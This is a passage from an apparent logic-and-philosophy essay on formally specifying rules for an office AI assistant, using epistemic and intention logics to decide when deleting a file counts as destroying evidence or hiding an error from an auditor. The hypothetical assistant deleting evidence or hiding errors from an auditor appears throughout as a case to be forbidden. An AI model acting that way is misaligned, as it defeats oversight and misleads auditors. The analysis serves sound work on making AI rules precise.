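Wang and Seligman (2018), in *When Names Are Not Commonly Known*, provide a semantics that handles both names and variables. In their example, Charles sees Bob kill Adam but doesn't know either man's name. Dave reads in the news that Bob killed Adam, but couldn't pick out either man in a line-up. Charles's knowledge is de re and Dave's is de dicto. To represent the difference, Wang and Seligman let a name refer to different things in different worlds, while a variable keeps the same value in all of them. Their names are names of agents, but the method works just as well for files:

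- B Evidence(*n*), where *n* is a name, is true if, in every world that the arrows reach, the file that *n* names *in that world* is evidence there.
- B Evidence(*x*), where *x* is a variable, is true if the file that is the value of *x* is evidence in every world that the arrows reach.

Suppose the auditor has asked for attachment 3 to an email. Attachment 3 is the company's ledger, file f1, but the assistant wrongly believes it is the holiday rota, file f2. Two worlds are enough to model this. Attachment 3 is f1 in the actual world, w1, and f2 in w2. Arrows run from both worlds to w2.

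| World | "Ledger" names | "Attachment 3" names | Files that are evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (the actual world) | f1 | f1 | f1 |
| w2 (the only world compatible with the assistant's beliefs) | f1 | f2 | f2 |

In w2, "attachment 3" names f2, which is evidence there, so B Evidence(attachment 3) is true in w1. B Evidence(ledger) is false in w1, because "ledger" names f1 in w2 and f1 is not evidence there. The two names refer to the same file in w1, but replacing "attachment 3" with "ledger" inside B changes the formula from true to false.

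Suppose the company states its rule by name, so that deleting *n* is forbidden if the assistant believes that *n* is evidence, and permitted otherwise. Deleting attachment 3 is then forbidden, and deleting the ledger is permitted. But in w1 these are the same deletion, since both remove f1, so the rule both forbids and permits it. (This assumes that exchanging names for the same file inside F doesn't change whether a statement is true, which is a question for the logic of prohibition.) Making belief an operator blocked the substitution inside B, but the conflict now arises between the rule's verdicts.

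The company might try to remove the conflict by allowing substitution inside B. Cohen reports an argument of Quine's that this has absurd consequences. One version uses closure under consequence. Let *p* and *q* be any two true statements, and suppose the assistant believes *p*. Let #*p* abbreviate "the number that is 1 if *p* is true and 0 otherwise", and likewise for #*q*.

1. B(#*p* = 1), because #*p* = 1 follows from *p*.
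2. #*p* = #*q*, because both numbers are 1.
3. B(#*q* = 1), by substitution.
4. B *q*, because *q* follows from #*q* = 1.

An assistant that believed a single truth would believe every truth, including every truth about which files are evidence.

A more modest change would forbid deleting a file if the assistant believes it to be evidence under at least one name. That forbids deleting f1, because of the name "attachment 3". But if descriptions count as names, the problem of the shortest spy returns. An assistant that believes the folder contains evidence also believes, ignoring ties, that the smallest piece of evidence in the folder is evidence. It would then break the rule by deleting whichever file fits that description, even if it had good reason to think that file was a price list.

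The rule with "for every *x*" uses no names. B Evidence(*x*) is false when *x* is f1, because f1 is not evidence in w2, and true when *x* is f2. The rule therefore forbids deleting f2, the holiday rota, but does not forbid deleting f1, the ledger the auditor asked for. The next table compares this rule with the original, which uses a name, for three instructions the assistant might carry out. The storage address in the last row leads to f2 in both worlds.

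| Instruction | File deleted | Rule stated by name | Rule with "for every *x*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete attachment 3 | f1 | forbidden | not forbidden |
| Delete the ledger | f1 | permitted | not forbidden |
| Delete the file at this storage address | f2 | forbidden | forbidden |

The verdict on f2 is no surprise, since a rule about belief also covers mistaken beliefs. The verdict on attachment 3 is harder to accept. An assistant that carries out this instruction correctly believes that it is destroying evidence, yet it does not break the quantified rule, because the file it deletes is f1 and the file it believes to be evidence is f2. A company could catch this case by forbidding the assistant to carry out the instruction "delete *n*" when it believes that *n* is evidence. The prohibition would then apply to instructions instead of files, so two instructions could get different verdicts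 without conflict.

In this model, each file either satisfies B Evidence(*x*) or doesn't, so quantifying in makes sense. Quine's Lemma fails because attachment 3 is f1 and B Evidence(attachment 3) is true, but f1 does not satisfy B Evidence(*x*).

But this result depends on the model's stipulation of which file is which in w2. Suppose instead that in w2 "attachment 3" named f1, "ledger" named f2, and f1 was the only evidence. The assistant would still believe that attachment 3 is evidence, that the ledger is not, and that they are different files. Every belief it could express without quantifying in would stay the same, because the two versions of w2 differ only in which file is called "attachment 3" and is evidence, and which is called "ledger" and is not. Yet the quantified rule would now forbid deleting f1 but not f2. A specifier could not work out which version is correct from anything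 the assistant could say about attachment 3 or the ledger.

Ralph's case has the same gap. The worlds compatible with his beliefs contain two men, one in a brown hat and one at the beach, and whoever builds the model must decide which of them, if either, is Ortcutt. This choice is unnecessary in Quine's proposal, which treats belief about a thing as a relation between a believer, a thing and a property. Ralph can then believe of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, without believing a contradiction. In Wang and Seligman's semantics, a KD45 believer cannot have both beliefs about the same value of *x*, because they cannot both be true in the same world.

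### Believing that some file is evidence

An assistant can also be unsure which file is evidence without confusing any names. Suppose it believes that exactly one of f1 and f2 is evidence but has no view on which. Its arrows lead to one world where only f1 is evidence and another where only f2 is. Then B ∃*x* Evidence(*x*) is true, because each world contains some evidence, but ∃*x* B Evidence(*x*) is false, because neither file is evidence in both worlds.

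The quantified rule forbids nothing in this case. The assistant may delete f1 and then f2, even though it knows that one of them is evidence, because it does not believe that f1 is evidence or that f2 is.

A rule that starts from B ∃*x* Evidence(*x*) avoids this result, but its condition doesn't single out a file to keep. The company could forbid deleting any file in the folder while the condition holds. In a folder of 500 files, the assistant would then have to keep all 500, even if it had ruled out 498 of them. Or the company could forbid only the deletion of every file, which lets the assistant delete f1 and hope. A better rule for this purpose goes back to a separate condition on each file:

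∀*x* ((File(*x*) ∧ ¬B ¬Evidence(*x*)) → F Delete(*x*))

This forbids deleting any file that the assistant has not ruled out as evidence. It covers f1 and f2 but not the other 498 files. In the earlier model with the ledger and the rota, it still does not forbid deleting f1, because the assistant is sure that f1 is not evidence.

Suppose that, in the undecided case, the assistant believes that attachment 3 is the one file the auditor wants, but doesn't know whether attachment 3 is f1 or f2. Then B Evidence(attachment 3) is true but ∃*x* B Evidence(*x*) is still false, because the assistant has no opinion about which file attachment 3 is. It would need one to get from this de dicto belief to a de re one. For knowledge, Hintikka expressed the corresponding condition as ∃*x* K(*x* = *b*). *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* (2019) explains that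 this formula means the agent knows who *b* is, because *b* refers to the same individual in every world that the agent's knowledge leaves open. *De Re Updates* (2021) gives the example of knowing who murdered Bob, rather than only that someone did.

For knowledge, the actual world is always among the worlds left open, so the individual in question has to be the right one. With B in place of K, this guarantee disappears. The assistant that takes attachment 3 to be the holiday rota satisfies ∃*x* B(*x* = attachment 3), but the value of *x* is f2. A specifier who wants its belief about attachment 3 to count as a belief about the file that will actually disappear needs a stronger condition:

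∃*x* (*x* = attachment 3 ∧ B(*x* = attachment 3))

The *x* outside B has to be the file that "attachment 3" really names, and the assistant has to believe that it is. In the model with the ledger and the rota, no file meets both requirements.

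## Fixing what names and variables refer to

In the two-file model, attachment 3 is f1, the ledger, but the assistant takes it for f2, the holiday rota. It believes that attachment 3 is evidence, yet the rule with "for every *x*" lets it delete f1. Logicians have proposed several ways to connect what an agent believes under a name with the thing the name refers to. Each has its own referential commitment, meaning what must exist and what the names and variables must refer to for the formula to be true.

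### Rigid terms

A rigid term refers to the same thing in every possible world. Variables in the two-file model already do this, so the simplest fix is to treat names like variables. If "attachment 3" is rigid, it names f1 in w2 as well as in w1. Then B Evidence(attachment 3) is true exactly when B Evidence(*x*) is true with f1 as the value of *x*, and replacing "attachment 3" with "ledger" inside B doesn't change the formula's truth value.

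Both names now pick out f1 in every world, so attachment 3 is the ledger in every world, and the assistant believes this. However w2 is rebuilt, the model no longer describes an assistant that has mixed up two files. Rebuilding w2 means choosing which of the assistant's other beliefs to keep. If f2 remains the only evidence in w2, the assistant no longer believes that attachment 3 is evidence, and it may delete f1. If f1 becomes evidence there, the rule forbids deleting f1, but the assistant also believes that the ledger is evidence, which the original assistant did not.

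Rigid names can also distort beliefs that have nothing to do with identity. Kishida (2022), in *Modal Reasoning and Theorizing in Quantified Modal Logic*, gives the example of an agent who has two crystals, α and β. She knows that one of them is γ, a crystal that someone once stole from her, and that γ does not dissolve in water but the other crystal does. She plans to put both in water to find out which is γ. Suppose it is α. If the names are rigid, α = γ in every world, so she already knows that α is γ and that it won't dissolve, and she would learn nothing from the experiment.

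Wang and Seligman point out that with several agents, rigid names also make it common knowledge whom each name refers to, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Rigid terms still suit identifiers the assistant is unlikely to confuse, such as a permanent number the file system gives each file, while names like "attachment 3" can stay non-rigid.

### Knowing what the thing is

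Another repair keeps names non-rigid. A belief under a name counts as a belief about a thing only if the agent meets the stronger form of Hintikka's condition for knowing who or what the thing is. Aloni (2005), in *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic*, states the principle as follows, for any name *t*:

∃*x* (*x* = *t* ∧ B(*x* = *t*)) → (B φ(*t*) → ∃*x* (*x* = *t* ∧ B φ(*x*)))

If the condition on the left holds, *t* refers to the same thing in the actual world and in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs, so the agent believes about that thing whatever it believes under the name *t*. "Attachment 3" does not meet the condition in the two-file model, so the rule does not forbid deleting f1.

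This repair exempts the confused assistant that caused the problem. It also relies on the notion of knowing who someone is, and Hintikka himself called the criteria for that "highly variable", in a passage quoted in Aloni's *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic*. In Aloni's example, the ace of hearts and the ace of spades lie face down, and a player wins $10 by choosing hearts and loses $10 by choosing spades. Someone discussing the rules of the game should say that the player knows which card wins, because the player knows it is the ace of hearts, but someone watching the player reach for a card should say that the player doesn't know, because the player doesn't know whether it is on the left or the right.

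An assistant about to delete a file is like the player reaching for a card. It may know that attachment 3 is the third attachment to the auditor's email, but that doesn't help if it doesn't know which folder entry its command will remove.

### Fixing the referent before the belief

In B Evidence(attachment 3), the name is inside B, so its reference depends on the worlds that the arrows reach. Two notations let a specifier look up the reference first and use the result inside B. Predicate abstraction turns "the assistant believes that *x* is evidence" into a property and applies it to whatever the name actually refers to:

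⟨λ*x*. B Evidence(*x*)⟩(attachment 3)

The assignment operator, which comes from the logic of computer programs, does the same job in a form that is easier to read:

[*x* := attachment 3] B Evidence(*x*)

Cohen, Tang and Wang (2021), in *De Re Updates*, give its truth condition. [*x* := *t*] φ is true in *w* if and only if φ is true in *w* when the value of *x* is whatever *t* names in *w*. In the two-file model, the calculation is:

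1. In w1, "attachment 3" names f1, so *x* gets the value f1.
2. The only arrow from w1 leads to w2, and *x* keeps its value there.
3. In w2, f1 is not evidence, so the formula is false in w1.

The order of the belief operator and the assignment can change whether a formula is true. In B [*x* := attachment 3] Evidence(*x*), we follow the arrow to w2 before assigning a value to *x*. "Attachment 3" names f2 in w2, and f2 is evidence there, so the formula is true. Wang and Seligman accordingly list the step from [*x* := *t*] K φ to K [*x* := *t*] φ as invalid when *t* is a name.

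With the assignment outside B, "attachment 3" must name a file in the actual world, but the assistant need not use or even know the name. A company can therefore write rules in its own vocabulary. For example, a rule about "exhibit A" can apply to an assistant that has never heard of exhibit A, provided it has a belief about the file itself. The operator makes explicit which reading the specifier has chosen, but the rule still doesn't forbid deleting f1, because on this reading the assistant has no belief that f1 is evidence.

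The assignment operator can also express Hintikka's condition, as [*x* := *t*] B(*x* = *t*). Cohen and colleagues model how an agent comes to satisfy this condition by combining the operator with a public announcement, which removes every world where the announced statement is false. Telling the assistant which file attachment 3 is means setting *x* to the file that the name actually refers to, then announcing that *x* = attachment 3. If that file is f1, an assistant that was unsure whether attachment 3 is f1 or f2 keeps only the worlds where it is f1. If it already believed that attachment 3 is evidence, it now believes this of f1, so the rule protects f1.

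The announcement doesn't help the assistant that mistakes attachment 3 for the rota. It removes w2, the only world compatible with the assistant's beliefs. This leaves no arrows, so the assistant believes every statement. Correcting a false belief requires a way to add worlds as well as remove them.

### Names that are good enough

Kaplan's repair allows an assistant to have a belief about f1 even though it is confused about what f1 is. Cohen (2008), in *Kaplan*, another set of lecture notes, gives the analysis, which for files becomes:

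∃α (R(α, *x*) ∧ B⟨α is evidence⟩)

Here α ranges over names and descriptions, and R(α, *x*) means that α represents *x* to the assistant. This requires three things:

- α denotes *x*.
- α is a name *of* *x* for the assistant, meaning that *x* played a suitable causal part in how the assistant came to use α.
- α is sufficiently vivid. A vivid name is the collection of images, names and partial descriptions that the agent uses to bring the thing to mind.

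"Attachment 3" denotes f1. If the assistant picked up the name from an email with f1 attached, the name is also "of" f1 in Kaplan's sense. It is less clear whether the name is vivid enough. The assistant wrongly thinks f1 is a rota, but that need not disqualify the name, because Kaplan did not require a vivid name to resemble its object. If "attachment 3" qualifies, the rule forbids deleting f1.

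The causal requirement excludes "the smallest piece of evidence in the folder" because an assistant can make up that description without having come across any particular file. The file that fits it may still be protected under another name. Similarly, Cohen notes that Ralph may happen to suspect the man who is the shortest spy because he once saw him on a bus.

Vividness is harder to defend. Kaplan later moved away from requiring a believer to be closely acquainted with the thing. Cohen rejects Kaplan's argument for this change, but gives his own examples of beliefs without a vivid name, such as thinking "You sound like Lauren Bacall" about someone he is talking to on the telephone. Requiring vivid names would favour an office assistant that deletes files after barely looking at them.

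Aloni argues that no fixed list of good names can work for ordinary reports of belief and desire. In a story by Andrea Bonomi, Swann plans to kill his wife Odette's lover without knowing who that is. The lover is Forcheville, the chief of the army. Theo, who works for Forcheville's security staff, correctly reports that Swann wants to kill the chief of the army. But if "Odette's lover" is a good enough name to make the report true, then Swann must also believe of the chief of the army that he is Odette's lover, which seems false.

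In a contrasting story by Bonomi, Leo sees Pio at the theatre in a jacket borrowed from Ugo, takes him for Ugo, and remarks that "that person" has climbed a certain mountain. Two months later, it would be odd to report that Leo believes Pio climbed it, even though Leo saw Pio clearly. Aloni concludes that whether a name is suitable depends on the conversation as well as on the believer's state of mind.

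A specifier can choose the list of names more easily than someone reporting a belief, because a rule about deletion has one purpose and the list can be fitted to it. The list could reasonably include every name that the assistant can use in a delete command. "Attachment 3" then qualifies if the software can find the file from it, but "the smallest piece of evidence" doesn't, because the software cannot identify which files are evidence. This test is more definite than vividness, and under it the rule protects f1.

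A file with several suitable names creates a further problem. Schwarz points out in *Epistemic counterparts 5* that he knows Canberra as the capital of Australia, as a city where he once lived and as the destination of a recent trip, and that it may be that none of these stands out when he says that it gets cold there. If "ledger" and "attachment 3" are both suitable names for f1, the assistant believes of f1 both that it is evidence and that it is not. Its beliefs are still consistent, but a rule that permits deletion whenever the assistant believes of a file that it is not evidence now permits what the prohibition forbids. The rule should instead permit deletion only if there is no suitable name under which the assistant believes the file to be evidence.

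### Variables for individual concepts

Rigid variables also have a drawback. If an agent's beliefs are consistent and it believes of *x* and *y* that they are different, then they are different. This is because *x* and *y* have different values in at least one world compatible with its beliefs, and rigid variables keep the same values in every world. Aloni reports Alonzo Church's complaint that George IV could then make two things distinct just by believing they were. Similarly, an assistant that has seen the file f1 in two folders could not mistakenly believe it was two files.

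One solution is to let variables range over individual concepts. An individual concept is a function that maps each world to the thing the concept picks out there. With two worlds and two files, there are four such functions.

| Concept | In w1 | In w2 | Does it pick out evidence in w2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always f1 | f1 | f1 | no |
| always f2 | f2 | f2 | yes |
| attachment 3 | f1 | f2 | yes |
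| the file that is not attachment 3 | f2 | f1 | no |

In this semantics, *x* = *y* is true in a world if the two concepts pick out the same thing there, and B Evidence(*x*) is true if *x* picks out evidence in every world the arrows reach. This solves the puzzle about Ralph, because "the man in the brown hat" and "the man at the beach" both pick out Ortcutt in the actual world but pick out different men in the worlds compatible with Ralph's beliefs. The semantics also protects f1, because the concept "attachment 3" picks out f1 in w1 and evidence in w2.

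Unfortunately, it protects far too much. Suppose the assistant believes that there is some evidence, and let *d* be any file at all, such as a lunch menu. The following concept always exists:

1. In the actual world, it picks out *d*.
2. In each world compatible with the assistant's beliefs, it picks out some file that is evidence there. There always is one, because the assistant believes that something is evidence.

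The assistant believes that the thing this concept picks out is evidence (step 2). That thing is the lunch menu (step 1). The rule therefore forbids deleting any file in the office, including the lunch menu.

The construction works whenever the assistant is wrong about anything the model includes, as in the two-file model. The actual world is then incompatible with the assistant's beliefs, so the two steps never apply to the same world. If the assistant has no false beliefs, the concept must pick out evidence in the actual world too, so the lunch menu is safe to delete. But every file that really is evidence still counts as one the assistant believes to be evidence, even if the assistant has never suspected it.

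Aloni shows that a trivial belief is enough to cause a similar problem. Ralph thinks that Yeltsin is the president of Russia, but the president is actually Putin. Ralph also believes that the president of Russia is the president of Russia. If concepts are unrestricted, it follows that he believes Putin to be the president.

The remedy is to restrict which concepts the variables range over. If a specifier allows only "always f1" and "always f2", the variables are rigid again and the rule does not forbid deleting f1. If the specifier also allows "attachment 3", the rule forbids deleting f1. Kaplan's conditions are one way to choose the concepts. According to Schwarz's summary of this approach in *Epistemic Counterparts 2*, an agent believes that *x* is F if there is a suitable role such that *x* actually plays it and the agent believes that whatever plays it is F.

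Aloni's later proposal restricts whole sets of concepts instead of judging each one separately. A conceptual cover is a set of concepts such that, in every world, each thing is picked out by exactly one of them. The table contains two covers:

- "always f1" and "always f2", which identify files by where they are stored;
- "attachment 3" and "the file that is not attachment 3", which identify them by their place in the email.

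"Always f1" and "attachment 3" do not form a cover, because in w1 both pick out f1 and neither picks out f2. The quantified rule forbids deleting f2 but not f1 under the storage cover, and f1 but not f2 under the email cover. The choice of cover likewise explains why the player in the card game both does and doesn't know which card wins.

A cover has only as many concepts as there are things, so it cannot contain a made-up concept for every file, but it can still be a bad choice. If the assistant believes that exactly one file is evidence, a cover consisting of "the evidence" and "the other file" makes the rule apply to the real evidence however little the assistant knows about it. Aloni relies on the norms of conversation to rule out such trivial covers, but a specification has to exclude them explicitly.

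Aloni's language allows different variables to range over different covers, so a cautious company could use both. With *x* ranging over the storage cover and *y* over the email cover, the rule becomes:

∀*x* ∀*y* ((File(*x*) ∧ *x* = *y* ∧ (B Evidence(*x*) ∨ B Evidence(*y*))) → F Delete(*x*))

This forbids deleting a file if the assistant believes it is evidence under at least one of the two ways of identifying it (∨ means "or"). It protects f1 and f2 but not the lunch menu.

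### Files that don't exist

So far every world has contained the same files. A model with this property has a fixed domain, the domain being the set of things that the quantifiers range over. With a fixed domain and rigid variables, two principles always hold:

- The Barcan formula: ∀*x* B φ → B ∀*x* φ
- The converse Barcan formula: B ∀*x* φ → ∀*x* B φ

Both become doubtful when an assistant is wrong about what exists. Suppose only f1 and f2 exist, but the assistant believes there is also f3, a secret letter to a supplier, and that f3 is the only evidence. With varying domains, f3 is in the domain of the worlds compatible with the assistant's beliefs but not in the domain of the actual world. The assistant believes that f1 is not evidence and that f2 is not evidence, so ∀*x* B ¬Evidence(*x*) is true. But it also believes that f3 is evidence, so B ∀*x* ¬Evidence(*x*) is false, and so is this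 instance of the Barcan formula.

The converse formula fails for a file the assistant has overlooked. Suppose f4 exists but is missing from every world compatible with the assistant's beliefs, and the assistant believes all files are price lists. Then B ∀*x* PriceList(*x*) is true. If only things that exist in a world can be price lists there, B PriceList(f4) is false.

An overlooked file is a more serious matter for the cautious rule from the previous section, which forbids deleting any file that the assistant has not ruled out as evidence. If f4 doesn't exist in a world, it isn't evidence there, so B ¬Evidence(f4) is true. The assistant has "ruled out" a file it has never heard of, and may delete it along with the rest of the folder. Adding an existence predicate fixes this:

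∀*x* ((File(*x*) ∧ ¬B(Exists(*x*) ∧ ¬Evidence(*x*))) → F Delete(*x*))

Suppose the assistant may delete a file only if it believes that the file exists and is not evidence. Kishida describes a logic in which a specifier can state assumptions about existence explicitly. A concept may have no value in some worlds, which is marked ∗, and *x* exists in the worlds where its value is not ∗. A property is "existence-implying" if only existing things have it, and a specifier can add an axiom that being evidence is existence-implying.

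A fixed domain can also handle these cases if it contains every file that might exist and a predicate marks those that do. The quantifier then ranges over f3 even in the actual world, but File(f3) is false there. Under either approach, an assistant that tries to delete the imaginary letter breaks no rule about files, since there is no file to delete. To prohibit the attempt, the company needs a rule about instructions or intentions.

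### Rules about every agent

The operator B has so far belonged to one assistant. A company with many assistants could give each its own operator, but then every new assistant would require a change to the language. In term-modal logic, the subscript on the operator is a term, which can be a variable, so quantifiers can range over agents as well as files. The rule that no agent may delete a file that it believes to be evidence becomes:

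∀*x* ∀*y* ((File(*y*) ∧ Bₓ Evidence(*y*)) → F Delete(*x*, *y*))

where Delete(*x*, *y*) means that agent *x* deletes *y*. The same language can describe an office of any size. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* gives the example of a server that fails after two employees have tampered with it. After the boss has read the log and announced that somebody made a mistake, ∀*x* Kₓ ∃*y* Mistake(*y*) is true, because everyone knows that someone made one. Only the boss knows who it was.

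Quantifying over agents also makes another repair possible. The company could forbid the assistant to delete any file that anyone believes to be evidence:

∀*y* ((File(*y*) ∧ ∃*x* Bₓ Evidence(*y*)) → F Delete(*y*))

The rule protects f1 if the auditor believes of f1 that it is evidence, whatever the assistant thinks attachment 3 is. But the assistant may be unable to find out what the auditor believes, and so may break the rule without knowing it.

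A name used as the subscript of K needs the same care as a name inside a belief. Wang and Seligman show that even positive introspection can fail. If *r* names a robot, Kᵣ φ does not imply Kᵣ Kᵣ φ, because *r* may name a different robot in some of the worlds the robot considers possible. Introspection holds again when the subscript is a variable.

Their main example, from earlier work by Grove, has a broken robot named *r* that calls for help and needs to know whether the maintenance robot, *m*, has heard. The sentence "*r* knows that *m* knows that *r* is broken" has four readings:

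- Kᵣ Kₘ Broken(*r*): *r* knows that the robot with the name *m* knows that the robot with the name *r* is broken.
- [*y* := *r*] Kᵣ Kₘ Broken(*y*): *r* knows that the robot with the name *m* knows of this very robot that it is broken.
- [*x* := *m*] Kᵣ Kₓ Broken(*r*): *r* knows of the maintenance robot that it knows that the robot with the name *r* is broken.
- [*x* := *m*] [*y* := *r*] Kᵣ Kₓ Broken(*y*): *r* knows of the maintenance robot that it knows of this very robot that it is broken.

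Only the last reading gives the broken robot good reason to expect help. On the other readings, *m* may not know which robot to repair, or *r* may not know that *m* is the one that does repairs. *Free Quantified Epistemic Logics* (Corsi and Orlandelli, 2013) also combines quantification over agents with a syntactic distinction between de re and de dicto uses of a term.

### Beliefs about oneself

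An agent can have a belief about itself without realising that it is about itself. In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, Bello, Licato and Bringsjord retell a well-known example by the philosopher John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar through a supermarket, thinking that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. He had a reason to look in his own trolley only when he realised that he was that shopper. An agent's belief about itself as itself, which it could express with "I", is called *de se*.

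The assignment operator doesn't capture whether an agent realises that a belief is about itself. If Perry had seen the messy shopper in a mirror without recognising himself, he would have had a belief about the right man and still not have checked his own trolley. Likewise, an assistant that doesn't realise it is assistant 4 may believe that assistant 4 must not delete f1, and still delete f1.

Some logics evaluate formulas at a pair of a world and an agent, so that "I" refers to the agent in the pair. Wang and Seligman report that Grove used such pairs, and the paper on social networks describes later logics that also use them. In those later logics, K N *p* means "I know that all my neighbours are *p*". But their arrows can change only the world, not the agent, so an agent cannot be unsure which agent it is. Representing an assistant that doesn't know whether it is assistant 4 or assistant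 5 also requires arrows between pairs with different agents. Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Epistemic Logic with Agentically Non-rigid Designators*, study a related kind of expression. They index knowledge with phrases such as "my buddy's boss's buddy", whose reference depends on whose buddy it is.

DCEC\*, a version of DCEC, instead has a special term. If *a* is an agent, *a*\* stands for *a* as *a* thinks of itself. The intention operator always uses this term, so that an agent intends that *it itself* will act:

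I(*a*, *t*, happens(action(*a*\*, α), *t*′))

This means that at time *t*, agent *a* intends that it itself perform an action of type α at time *t*′. Obligation works similarly. One inference rule derives an agent's intention from a conditional obligation, but only if the agent believes that the condition holds and that the obligation applies to it itself, not merely to assistant 4.

Bello and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot with a virus that makes it attack injured comrades whenever it intends to help them. Without axioms about its own intentions, the robot inferred from its behaviour that it intended harm, and its reasoning ended in contradiction because it also intended to help. With such axioms, it recognised that the attack matched none of its intentions and shut itself down. The test used one scripted scenario with axioms written for it, so it shows that the notation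 can make a difference but not that it would work reliably. DCEC\* also does not use possible worlds and gives *a*\* its meaning through inference rules, so no model specifies what *a*\* refers to.

None of this affects the verdict on f1, because the assistant is mistaken there about a file, not about itself. The table compares the repairs.

| Repair | Referential commitment | Does the rule forbid deleting f1? | Typical failure |
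|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid terms | "Attachment 3" names f1 in every world | Depends on how one rebuilds w2 | Cannot represent a mistake about identity |
| Knowing what the thing is | "Attachment 3" names one file in the actual world and in all worlds compatible with the assistant's beliefs | No | Exempts a confused assistant |
| Predicate abstraction or assignment | "Attachment 3" names a file in the actual world | No | The assistant cannot take one file for two |
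| Vivid names | Some name denotes the file, comes from it and is vivid | Yes, if "attachment 3" qualifies | No clear test of which names qualify |
| All individual concepts | Some concept picks out the file in the actual world and evidence in the assistant's belief worlds | Yes | Can protect every file in the office |
| A conceptual cover | Exactly one concept in the cover picks out each file in each world | Yes with the email cover, no with the storage cover | The verdict depends on the choice of cover |
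| Varying domains | The file exists in the actual world | No | Can treat an overlooked file as ruled out |
| Anyone's belief (term-modal logic) | Some agent has a belief about the file itself | Yes, if the auditor believes it of f1 | The assistant may not know what others believe |
| De se terms | The agent thinks of itself as "I" | No effect | Does not help with mistakes about files |

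## Stating an intention

The clause about intention forbids the assistant from deleting any file in order to hide something from the auditor. To formalise it, a specifier must either define the operator I in terms of other notions or take it as basic.

### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, take the first approach. In their logic a possible world is a timeline, a single sequence of events. Belief arrows lead to the timelines the agent thinks it may be on. Preference arrows lead to some of those same timelines, and Pref φ is true if φ is true on all the timelines they reach. Meyer and colleagues and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, which has four steps:

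1. Achievement goal: AGoal φ means Pref ◇φ ∧ B ¬φ, where ◇φ means that φ is true now or later. The agent prefers that φ come true and believes that it isn't true yet.
2. Persistent goal: PGoal φ means that the agent has the achievement goal φ and keeps it until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
3. Intending an action *a*: PGoal Done([B Happens *a*]?; *a*). The question mark means that the formula in brackets is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". The agent is committed to having done *a* right after believing that it was about to do *a*.
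4. Intending an outcome φ: in the simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, the agent has the persistent goal φ and believes that some action of its own will bring φ about.

The belief in step 3 excludes accidents. Suppose the assistant intends to delete a log tonight, but this afternoon it runs a command meant for old photographs that deletes the log. The assistant got the result it wanted, but it hasn't carried out its intention because it did not believe it was about to delete the log.

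The formula I Hidden(*y*) states the assistant's intention better than the simpler I ¬Sees(auditor, *f*). An achievement goal has to be something the agent believes is not yet true, and ¬Sees(auditor, *f*) is normally true already because the auditor hasn't seen *f* yet. Hidden(*y*) means that the auditor can no longer find *y*, which is false while the file is in the folder and can become true when the assistant deletes it.

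The conditions for dropping a goal also affect who breaks the rule. Suppose an assistant deletes a log to hide an error, doesn't check whether the auditor has another copy, and loses interest. It gave up the goal without believing either that the error was hidden or that it never would be. It therefore never had a persistent goal, so by this definition it never intended to hide the error. Cohen and Levesque's original version also lets an agent drop a goal for some other reason. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who has forgotten the dormitory key and plans to climb the wall, but drops the plan when someone else opens the door. With this extra condition, the rule could cover the careless assistant, but the specifier would have to say which reasons count.

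Creel and colleagues discuss further objections by Munindar Singh, including that the logic prevents an agent from intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row. After the first time, the agent believes it has just done the action, so having done it is no longer an achievement goal. If the assistant runs the command "delete the oldest log" twice, only the first deletion is intentional. Creel and colleagues respond by requiring that an agent intend an action together with a desired outcome, since the two deletions can have different outcomes. This requirement fits the words "in order to", because an agent then never intends an action for its own sake.

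### Intention as an operator of its own

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman in treating intention as basic. Each possible world is a time tree with a single past and a branching future. The branches represent the choices open to the agent, and the different trees represent its uncertainty about the facts. A statement is optional if it is true in at least one future of the tree, and inevitable if it is true in all of them.

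Belief, goal and intention each have arrows to a set of trees. Every belief tree must contain a goal tree as a part, with the same facts but possibly fewer futures. Every goal tree must contain an intention tree in the same way. The agent therefore narrows down its options, first to the futures it wants and then to those it has committed itself to. The main axioms are:

- I α → Goal α, and Goal α → B α, provided α makes no claim about what is inevitable.
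- I does(*e*) → does(*e*), for a single basic action *e*. The agent does what it intends to do next, though it may fail.
- I φ → B I φ, Goal φ → B Goal φ, and I φ → Goal I φ.
- done(*e*) → B done(*e*). The agent notices which basic actions have taken place.
- I φ → inevitable ◇¬I φ. The agent eventually gives up every intention, whether or not it has succeeded.

Belief obeys KD45. Goals and intentions obey axioms K and D and the rule of necessitation, so they are consistent and closed under implication.

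Suppose the assistant intends that an error will inevitably become hidden. By the first axiom, it believes the error is hidden in at least one future, but it needn't believe that it will succeed. It also believes that it has this intention, so it can notice that the rule applies. The last axiom is awkward for a secret the assistant means to keep for good. Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting this axiom to intentions about actions if necessary.

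This account treats commitment separately from the meaning of I. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it when success is no longer among its goals. Under this account, the assistant that deleted the log and then lost interest did intend to hide the error, because an intention doesn't have to last.

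With the time operators left out, a first version of the clause is:

∀*x* ∀*y* ((File(*x*) ∧ I Hidden(*y*) ∧ B(Delete(*x*) → Hidden(*y*))) → F Delete(*x*))

Without the part about belief, the formula would prohibit an assistant with one secret from deleting any file. But the formula still doesn't quite express "in order to". Suppose the assistant plans to hide an error by editing a log tomorrow, and today it deletes the same log only because the clean-up schedule requires it. The formula forbids this deletion, although the assistant didn't delete the log to hide the error.

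### The foreseen side effect

An agent can foresee an effect of its action without intending it. The usual example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes this will hurt, but doesn't intend to be in pain. Similarly, suppose the assistant deletes a log to free space on a full disk. The log is the only record of an error, so deleting it also hides the error from the auditor. The assistant knows this but doesn't care whether the auditor finds the error.

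Cohen and Levesque say that, under their definition, agents need not intend every side effect they foresee. Whether this holds here depends on what the assistant goes on to believe. In one case, the assistant remains certain until the deletion that it will delete the log, and that this will free the disk and hide the error.

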